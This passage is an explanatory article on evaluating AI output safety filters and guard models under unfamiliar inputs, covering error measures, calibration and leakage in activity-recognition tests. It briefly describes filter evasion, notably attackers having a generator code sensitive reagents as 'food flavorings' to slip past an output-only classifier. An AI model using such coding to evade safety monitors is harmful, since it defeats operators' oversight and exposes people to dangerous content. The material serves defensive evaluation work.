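# Testing output safety filters on unfamiliar inputs

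## What output safety filters do and when an input is unfamiliar

An output safety filter is a classifier that reads an AI model's output and decides whether it may reach the user. The model that produces the output is called the generator. Output safety filters are also called guard models, guardrails or safety classifiers. Companies that run chatbots use them because refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, fails against some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal).

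A developer trains a filter on labelled examples and usually reports its accuracy on other examples from the same source. These test examples are in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced them and the training data. In use, the filter also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source or process that the training data did not cover. For example, the text may be in a language missing from the training data, or come from a generator that did not exist when the developer trained the filter. The published accuracy is weak evidence of how well the filter classifies such inputs.

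### One request, from prompt to decision

When a user asks a chatbot how to purify a certain chemical, some systems first run a prompt filter on the question. If the question passes, the generator starts writing its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the output filter gives the text a score, typically a probability that the text is harmful. The system blocks the answer if the score is at or above a threshold the operator chose in advance, and otherwise sends it to the user.

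Chatbots show an answer while the generator is still writing it, so the filter often has to judge an unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that scores the answer again at every token. Each score is a prediction about the whole answer based on the part written so far. The system stops the answer once a score passes the threshold, but it can't take back the text the user has already seen. The filter's protection also depends on the software that acts on its scores. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and for a while one participant's report appeared to show a full defeat of the filter.

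A system can also hand the case over to another model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The filter passes text that scores at or below τ₁ and blocks text that scores at or above τ₂. A large language model reads anything in between and decides. They filter prompts, but the same rule would work for outputs. Handing over 8% of cases gave a lower error than either the low-compute filter or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

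A prompt filter checks the request before the generator has refused or answered it. An output filter checks the response itself. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that gives a harmful answer, recommending that the user steal one from a zoo.

A filter that reads only the output can miss harm that is clear only from the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Anthropic's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They report that attackers got a generator to refer to sensitive reagents as "food flavorings", which a filter that never saw the prompt could not decode. They replaced the separate prompt and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with its prompt. Red-teamers (people who attack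 a system to test it) found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of filters. An improvement is plausible, but the counts are small, since 226,000 attempts at the older rate would have found about four. The two systems also guarded different generators.

### How developers build a filter

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) specifically for safety filtering. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and had an internal Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each response separately as safe or as belonging to one of six categories of harm. This gave 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. In use, the filter receives the conversation and descriptions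 of the categories, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. The probability of that token is the score.

To test the filter on its home ground, Inan and colleagues split the dataset at random, three parts for training and one for testing. Every test item therefore shares its prompt source, its response generator and its labellers with the training items. It would be hard to construct a more familiar test. (They also tested on two public datasets with other definitions of harm.)

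OpenAI went further in letting the user of a filter set the rules. Its two gpt-oss-safeguard models take any written policy along with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the traditional method, in which a classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples without ever seeing it. OpenAI trained an internal forerunner, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two open models doesn't state how many labelled examples were used to train them or where the examples came from. OpenAI concedes there that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

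Anthropic starts building its filters from written rules alone. The rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, list what is permitted (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what is not (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without harmlessness training writes queries that cover the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate more attacks. It also adds harmless prompts and outputs from outside contractors to reduce false alarms. The filter therefore learns what counts as harmful largely from text written by a language model, and its unfamiliar inputs will include whatever real people write that the model's examples don't cover. The exchange classifier of 2026 is built the same way.

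A probe reads no text. As the generator processes each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a linear probe weights those numbers, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at the current token, training adjusts w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The generator has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token for one mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for running a small separate language model. They trained their experimental probe on about a quarter of the exchange classifier's examples, using labels from a larger filter, so the labels probably include some of that filter's mistakes. When the company changes the generator, the probe's input changes even if the text stays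 the same.

### What the large laboratories say they run

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mentions production classifiers, system-level monitors and offline detection, in addition to the generator's own refusals. A new monitor also inspects the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. The card's jailbreak scores come from runs without the production safeguards, so they measure only the generator and not the filters.

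OpenAI had described the mechanism in more detail a year earlier. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers identify conversations on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then checks those conversations against a detailed list of harms. OpenAI reported that this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times Haiku's. Over a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on it, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%. This filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for harassment or self-harm would face far more borderline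 text.

In Google's published account, Kramár and colleagues studied probes only on prompts and left probes on outputs to future work. They write that their findings informed the probes against cyber-attack misuse now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their results are still relevant to output filters, because the probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

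Write x for what the filter reads and y for the correct label, harmful or harmless. Training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), and distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the filter meets in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, according to which of three probabilities changes. P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is the share of inputs that are harmful, and P(y|x) is how likely a given input is to count as harmful.

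In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 harmless conversations that the team machine-translated into Swahili. The text is unfamiliar to a filter trained on English, but the correct label has not changed. Unfamiliar text can be harmless, so a filter that blocked everything unfamiliar would wrongly block all 500 conversations. Smaller shifts also happen unplanned. Anthropic set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Nearly all of both collections is presumably harmless, so most of the difference must come from what users were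 writing about.

Label shift is a change in the share of harmful items, P(y), while the characteristics of harmful and harmless items stay the same. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1 output in 100 is harmful, the filter makes 9,000 correct blocks and 990 wrong ones per million outputs. On a service where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it makes 90 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones per million. More than nine in ten blocks are then mistakes, even though the filter still blocks the same percentage of harmful outputs and of harmless ones.

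Concept shift is a change in the definition of harm, which changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim et al., 2025), which describes a filter built for the gaming platform Roblox, gives the example of dating content. Such content may be fine in a product for adults but is inappropriate in one for under-18s. The same sentence therefore has a different correct label in each product, and a filter that learned the rule for adults will be confidently wrong under the rule for under-18s. Definitions also change over time as regulations and products change.

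The kind of shift depends partly on what x includes. For a filter that reads only outputs, the "food flavorings" trick changes P(y|x), because text that used to be an innocent recipe is now sometimes a disguised synthesis. If x also includes the prompt, the filter can see the coding instructions, and the problem becomes one of unfamiliar inputs. Something similar happens when a model like gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as part of its input. A new definition of harm no longer makes its training labels wrong, but the model now has to apply a policy it may never have seen. How much this reduces the difficulty is an empirical question. On its own test, which counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of several policies, OpenAI reports 46.3% for the larger model.

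### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

People often use "unfamiliar" for three situations that need different tests.

A rare input comes from the same distribution as the training data but seldom appears. Of the 13,997 prompts in Llama Guard's dataset, 89 concerned suicide and self-harm and 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons. A random quarter of the 96 self-harm responses is about 24 test items, too few to measure performance on that category well or to noticeably affect overall accuracy. The remedy is more data of the same kind.

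A shifted input comes from a different distribution, where it may be very common. For example, long conversations are ordinary for a coding assistant, even if the filter's developer trained the filter only on short ones. Collecting more test items from the old source will never reveal the filter's failures on such inputs. For an output filter, the shift can also be entirely in the response. Feng and colleagues built some of their test sets from ordinary prompts with unusual responses, including extreme flattery and attempts to control the user, so checking the prompts alone would reveal nothing odd.

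An adversarial input is one that somebody chose because it gets past the filter. Attackers see what the filter blocks and try again, so testers have no fixed distribution to sample from and instead measure the effort spent on attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found one serious vulnerability. An attacker who learns of that vulnerability will use it every time, so the chance that the next attack succeeds is not one in 198,000.

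The categories overlap, and jailbreaks cause most of the confusion. A fixed set of old jailbreaks is a sample of shifted inputs. Testing on it shows whether a filter handles attacks that worked on other systems, but a good score is no evidence of how the filter would handle an attacker who adapts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they improved their probes on long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

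### What an outsider cannot know

All of these distinctions compare an input with the training data, which are mostly unpublished for commercial filters. Nandwana and colleagues complain that work on guard models often uses proprietary or closed datasets. Some of this secrecy is justified. Sharma and colleagues leave out details of their method to protect the system, and OpenAI keeps a fuller safeguards report internal because parts of it could help attackers.

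An outside tester who tries a filter on Swahili medical advice therefore cannot be sure what a good or bad result means. If the filter does well, it may have generalised, or its developer may have trained it on Swahili medical advice. If it does badly, the training data may have lacked the subject, or the filter may have learned it poorly. Disclosing the last stage of training only partly resolves this uncertainty. The Roblox team names the public datasets it used and describes how it generated the rest of its 384,000 examples, but it built the filter on a Llama model that Meta had already tuned, and a tester cannot learn from those examples what Meta's tuning covered.

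Feng and colleagues argue that the safety datasets behind existing filters are so large that finding several kinds of failure outside them would be a research project in itself, and that developers would probably train the next generation of filters on any failures found. They instead train their own filters on a restricted dataset, so that they know what they left out. This makes a controlled experiment possible, but the filters it tests have not been deployed.

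## How a filter's errors are measured

A filter can pass a harmful output or block a harmless one. Changing its threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, so a test result means little unless it covers both. Common measures differ mainly in how they combine the two mistakes, and some change with the make-up of the test set even when the filter stays the same.

### Four counts and their ratios

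Suppose an operator has fixed the threshold and runs the filter on outputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Each output is then harmful and blocked (a true positive, TP), harmful and passed (a false negative, FN), harmless and blocked (a false positive, FP) or harmless and passed (a true negative, TN). The common measures are ratios of these counts:

- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
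- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Precision is the share of blocks that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

The false-positive rate is calculated only from harmless items and recall only from harmful ones, so neither depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. Precision, F1 and accuracy do. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, treats a high F1 as a sign that a filter blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. That holds for the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set but may not hold for the mix in real traffic.

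### Setting a threshold

An operator can set a filter's threshold to block 1% of harmless outputs by scoring harmless outputs that the filter did not train on and sorting the scores. With 10,000 outputs, the threshold is the 100th highest score. The operator then scores a set of harmful outputs, and the share at or above the threshold is the recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Ties can make exactly 1% impossible. If 300 of the 10,000 harmless outputs share the top score, the filter has to block all of them or none.

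Setting the threshold this way requires only harmless examples, which are much easier to collect than harmful ones. But the 1% false positive rate only holds for traffic like the sample, and it can change when the company updates the generator. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this problem for probes.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes another way to set the threshold, at the lowest score among all known harmful items. The filter then catches all of those items, but nothing limits its false-positive rate, and a single harmful item with an unusually low score lowers the threshold.

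Whichever rule the operator uses, the threshold should be set on different data from the final test. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) does this for a classifier that looks for internal ocean waves in satellite radar images, setting the threshold on a development set without using the sealed test set.

Error rates can also be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) counts the errors again at 21 reported operating points of text-similarity guardrails, where the public code had estimated the rates by interpolating between thresholds. For one simple classifier, the reported false-positive rate was 50.0%, but direct counting gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500).

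### A worked example with rare harm

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Two filters both have a false-positive rate of 1%, so each blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. One has 90% recall and the other has 40%. The last column shows the results with no filter.

| | 90% recall | 40% recall | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs blocked | 90 | 40 | 0 |
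| Harmful outputs passed | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 9,999 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.89% | 0.40% | undefined |
| F1 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 98.999% | 98.994% | 99.990% |

The second filter lets through six times as many harmful outputs as the first, yet their accuracies differ by 0.005 percentage points. Using no filter gives higher accuracy than either. Both filters have poor precision because false alarms outnumber correct blocks by 111 to 1 for the first and 250 to 1 for the second. The first filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its blocks to be correct.

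On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, a balance typical of published benchmarks, label shift alone changes the same two filters' precision to 98.9% for the first and 97.6% for the second. A reader who sees 97.6% could easily take the second filter for a good one, even though its recall is still 40%.

The same problem occurs within the harmful items, because benchmarks rarely include each kind of harm in proportion to how often users meet it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a generator's failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, so a 1% failure rate counts for far more on a common harm than on a rare one. Filter tests could weight recall in the same way, though this would give little weight to rare harms, which may be the most serious.

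### Measures that need no threshold

AUROC compares scores directly:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a random harmful item and s₋ that of a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it is useful for comparing how well two filters separate the classes, but a filter with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold in use.

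Two filters with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a low false-positive rate. In a hypothetical example, one filter scores 90% of harmful items above every harmless item, and the other 10% have scores distributed like those of harmless items. A second filter scores every harmful item above the same 95% of harmless items and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first has a recall of about 90% and the second has a recall of zero. For this reason, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues for reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, which is already customary in research on membership inference (attacks that work out whether a given item was in a model's training data).

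A filter can also rank items well but have a badly placed threshold. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models on seven benchmarks at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On one set of responses, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 90.9%, but its F1 at 0.5 was only 26.2%. AUPRC, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. The model's scores separated harmful from harmless responses fairly well, but most harmful responses must have scored below 0.5. A user could lower the threshold, but would need labelled data of the right kind to know that it was too high.

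### Whether the stated probability can be trusted

A filter is calibrated if, among the decisions it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. Confidence here means the probability of the label that the filter chose, so for a safe-or-unsafe decision it runs from 50% to 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The tester sorts the N test items into M bins by confidence and computes

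ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of items in bin m, acc is the share of them that the filter judged correctly and conf is their average confidence. If a filter is 95% confident on 100 items and right on 80, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. All nine models can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. The table gives their average ECE over seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. The remaining benchmark consisted of jailbreaks.

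| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% |

Every average ECE is above 10%, which Liu and colleagues describe as poor calibration. The usual fault was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

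Calibration on responses also depended on which model wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE on answers to jailbreaks was 10.5% for Llama 2 and 49.4% for Solar, a model from another developer. Unfamiliar input may explain this gap, since Llama Guard was trained on responses from internal Llama models. However, WildGuard's ECE also varied, from 9.2% to 37.3%, even though it was trained on responses from a wider range of models.

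On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its decisions were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong decisions. If both figures are right, most of the ECE came from correct decisions made with too little confidence.

Lek and colleagues repeated such measurements on newer models. Average ECE ranged from 8.8% for their own filter to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model, with Qwen3Guard's largest version at 13.8%. ECE still varied by dataset, from 3.2% to 26.9% for that version of Qwen3Guard. These lower averages are not good evidence of progress since 2024, because the two teams got different results even for the same filter on the same dataset. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation set, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% and Lek and colleagues 20.6%. The difference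 presumably comes from how each team prepared the data or computed confidence, and it is larger than most of the differences between filters.

ECE also treats a gap of 20 points in one decision the same as a gap of one point in each of twenty decisions. For this reason, Lek and colleagues add the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. It grows very large for confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have nearly the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their negative log-likelihoods are 1.69 and 0.50. Good calibration doesn't make a filter useful. On the service with 100 harmful outputs in a million, a classifier that gives every output a 0.01% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated but never blocks anything.

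### Prompts that leak into the verdict on a response

A filter's judgment of a response can depend on the prompt, even when a test measures prompts and responses separately. Liu and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced each response with a single space. Llama Guard's average probability that the blank response was safe was 62% after safe prompts and 29% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses, showed no increase.

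A test set in which all the harmful responses follow harmful prompts will overstate how well some filters classify responses. The set must also include harmless answers to harmful prompts, such as refusals.

### The direction of errors, and whom to ask for help

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) puts seven safety benchmarks into one format, with about 200 items from each and equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. It tests whether six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards flag each item. Only one benchmark pairs prompts with responses, and the rest contain prompts, dialogue or statements.

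The models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but two of them missed a lot:

| Guard model | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
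| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the general models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms its developer didn't intend it to catch. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks named after them, which inflates their scores on those benchmarks.

Whether the general models err toward false alarms or toward misses depends partly on the question format. The models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). When Hu swapped the letters, the direction of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In one of these, OLMo's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

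All six general models were overconfident, and Hu tested a standard correction called temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds z of a decision by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. The best value for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a stated 99% into about 62%. Across the six models, scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions at a threshold of 50%, because dividing by a positive number preserves the sign of z, and it also preserves the order of the items. An operator with a threshold of 90%, for example, would have to convert that threshold too, or the filter would block much less.

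These gains come from fitting T on half of the items and testing on the other half, so the fitting and test data came from the same sources. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one benchmark and applied it to the others, which is closer to what happens with unfamiliar inputs. For responses, average ECE fell in eight of the nine guard models, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and rose for MD-Judge from 11.4% to 14.5%. A correction fitted on familiar data seems to lose most of its benefit on other data, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two studies corrected different models.

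Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful if the mistakes are concentrated among the least confident decisions, because an operator can send those to a human. Google DeepMind's two thresholds apply the same idea, with a larger model in place of the human. Hu removed the less confident half of each model's decisions and measured the error rate on the rest. It fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Confidence thus ranks errors well enough to help with the better models, but most services could not review 500,000 of every million outputs. When only a fifth of decisions were removed, the error rates were 7.3% for Qwen and 29.0% for OLMo.

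### Ranking filters by recall alone

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, the largest recent comparison of open guard models. They ranked the models by recall, the share of harmful prompts a model flags, because they considered missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard came first with 84.0%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came second to last with 24.9%.

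*ROD-Dataset* (2026) makes the same argument about a camera system that warns pedestrians of obstacles. The user can ignore the vibration from a false alarm, but walks into an obstacle that the system misses. A false alarm from an output filter is more harmful than one from the camera system, because the user loses the answer.

Ranking filters by recall alone is also flawed, because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100% and would beat all 14 models. F1 only partly fixes this. Since 54.7% of the test prompts are harmful, blocking everything would give an F1 of 70.7% and seventh place. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes the general point, about software that audits code, that recall reported without its false-positive rate cannot be applied to another setting.

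Harsh and colleagues do not state false-positive rates, but they follow from the recall, the precision and the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Guard model | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
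| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen Guard appears twice because it has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have put the model tenth. The two rows are in effect two thresholds of one filter, and they allow a fairer comparison. At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen Guard catches 47% of harmful prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard 25%, so Qwen Guard's lead over that model is real on this test. Its lead over Nemotron is doubtful. Choosing at random between Qwen Guard's two settings, in the proportion that gives a 31% false-positive rate, would yield a recall of about 70%, below Nemotron's 77%. The probabilities behind Qwen Guard's labels might do better, but nobody can tell from the published figures. (The paper's charts of errors imply higher false-positive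 rates for several models, including 39% for Nemotron and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The table here uses the published recall and precision, which agree with the published accuracy.)

The false-alarm rates are high partly because of how the harmless prompts were labeled. These prompts all come from one dataset and were labeled harmless if an automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or below. More than half score between 0.4 and 0.5, so many of the "false alarms" are on borderline text. The test also contains no responses, so it is at best indirect evidence about output filters.

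Reporting both errors can reveal large differences between filters with similar recall. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful queries and 0.1% of the harmless ones. At these rates, a million queries with 100 harmful ones would produce roughly 64,000 false alarms from Llama Guard, 13,000 from ShieldGemma and 1,000 from OpenAI's service.

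How many false alarms are worth one more catch depends on the harm. Hu writes the expected cost per item as

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − recall)

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With 1% of items harmful and λ at 10, the cheapest of the six general models is OLMo, which misses more than half of the harm. By the same formula, having no filter would be cheaper still, and OLMo only becomes worth running when a miss costs about 21 times as much as a false alarm. In the worked example, where harm is a hundred times rarer, the filter with 90% recall needs a ratio of 111. That may be too much to ask for rude language, but for instructions on making a weapon an operator could reasonably set λ in the thousands or higher.

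## How activity recognition from body-worn sensors is tested on new people and devices

A test set can resemble the training data more closely than its makers intended. This problem is well documented in human activity recognition, where researchers train classifiers to identify what a person is doing from a body-worn sensor. It is easy to study there because the datasets usually record who wore the sensor, what device it was and where on the body it was worn.

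### From a signal to labelled windows

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, often 20 to 100 times a second. Researchers cut this signal into windows of a few seconds, and a classifier labels each window with an activity such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. At 50 measurements a second, a 5-second window from one accelerometer contains 750 numbers.

The windows often overlap, which gives more training examples and faster decisions. With 50% overlap, the second half of one window is the first half of the next. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) describes 5-second windows that start every 200 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows share 96% of their measurements.

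Many earlier studies cut the sensor recordings into windows and then split the windows at random into training and test data. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, each window is randomly assigned to one of ten groups. The classifier is trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, and this is repeated until each group has been the test set. With 50% overlap, the two neighbours of a test window together contain all of its measurements, and each neighbour has a 90% chance of being in the training data. So for about 81% of test windows, the classifier has already trained on every measurement, and for 99% it has trained on at least half of them.

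Even after the overlap between windows is removed, the same person's windows are still in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by learning how these particular people walk. Overlapping windows and shared people are both forms of leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training.

### How much leakage adds to accuracy

Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, a benchmark of activity recognition on small devices, say that avoiding this leakage lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The figure comes from Jordao, Nazare and colleagues (2018), in *Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data*, who tested seven recognition methods on seven public datasets, though some methods could not run on every dataset. They divided the data in four ways and reported a drop of ten points "on average", without showing how they calculated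 it. The first column below averages their results over the seven datasets, and the other two each show a single dataset.

| How the data were divided | Seven datasets | PAMAP2 | USC-HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 50% overlap | 76.9% | 94.6% | 85.4% |
| At random, no overlap | 73.9% | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| By whole recordings | 71.1% | 77.2% | 83.1% |
| By person | 65.4% | 78.2% | 72.1% |

Removing the overlap lowers the score by 3 points, though some of that drop may come from having fewer training windows. Holding out whole recordings lowers it by 5.9 points, and holding out whole people by 11.5. Ten points is therefore a fair round figure for the drop from testing on new people, but too high for the drop from separating the recordings.

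Accuracy falls at different stages on the two individual datasets, probably because their makers collected them differently. PAMAP2 has 108 recordings of 10 people doing 12 activities, about one for each combination of person and activity. Holding out a recording therefore usually removes every example of that person doing that activity from the training data. USC-HAD has nearly five recordings for each combination, so the classifier can still learn from the same person doing the same activity on another occasion. Its accuracy on USC-HAD hardly falls until all of a person's recordings are held out.

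### Leave-one-subject-out testing

The standard remedy is leave-one-subject-out testing. For a dataset with N people, the tester

1. sets aside all the data from person i;
2. works out any rescaling of the signal, such as subtracting its mean, from the other N − 1 people only;
3. trains the classifier on those people, keeping back part of their data to decide when to stop;
4. measures the accuracy aᵢ on person i;
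5. repeats this for every person and reports the average, (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ.

Overlapping windows cause no problem here, because all of a person's windows are on the same side of the split. However, this procedure requires a lot of training. Burzer and colleagues use it for datasets of up to ten people and divide larger ones into ten groups of people, which cut their training runs from 25,688 to 10,564.

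One study tested 16 neural networks and three older methods on 29 datasets. For each dataset, it compared the score on new people with the score on held-back windows from the training people, after removing any training windows that overlapped the held-back ones. The remaining difference comes from the change of person. Its median across the datasets was 15.0 points of F1 (averaged over activities), about three times the typical spread between classifiers on one dataset. Having a new wearer therefore affected the score much more than the choice among the better classifiers did.

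The drop was only 3.9 points on UCI-HAR, a laboratory dataset of scripted activities, but 46.2 points on a dataset recorded during people's daily lives. The size of the drop had almost no correlation with the number of people in a dataset (rank correlation −0.07). Burzer and colleagues conclude that varied recording conditions matter and that adding more people under the same conditions does not close the gap. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes beyond the evidence because they compared different datasets rather than adding people to one. The dataset with the most people, 94, also mixes several devices and body positions, which could hide a benefit from having more people.

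The average over people can also be very uncertain. For one method on PAMAP2, Jordao and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 71% with a confidence interval from 52% to 90%. With intervals this wide, they could not statistically distinguish most of the methods. They suggest repeating the test ten times with a random 80% of the training windows, which gives much narrower intervals. But these intervals only show how much the result depends on the choice of training windows. For estimating how well the method will do on a new person, the sample size is still ten people, even though they supplied about 7,500 windows.

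### New positions, datasets and times

A new wearer is only one kind of unfamiliar input. Researchers call a group of data with a common origin a domain, and a benchmark for image classifiers called DomainBed set the usual way of testing across domains: train on all of them but one, test on the one left out, and repeat. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HAROOD*, apply this to six sensor datasets and four kinds of shift:

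- For a change of person, they divide each of the six datasets into four or five groups of people.
- For a change of sensor position, they use one dataset with sensors at five places on the body.
- For a change of dataset, they treat four datasets as four domains and keep six classes of activity.
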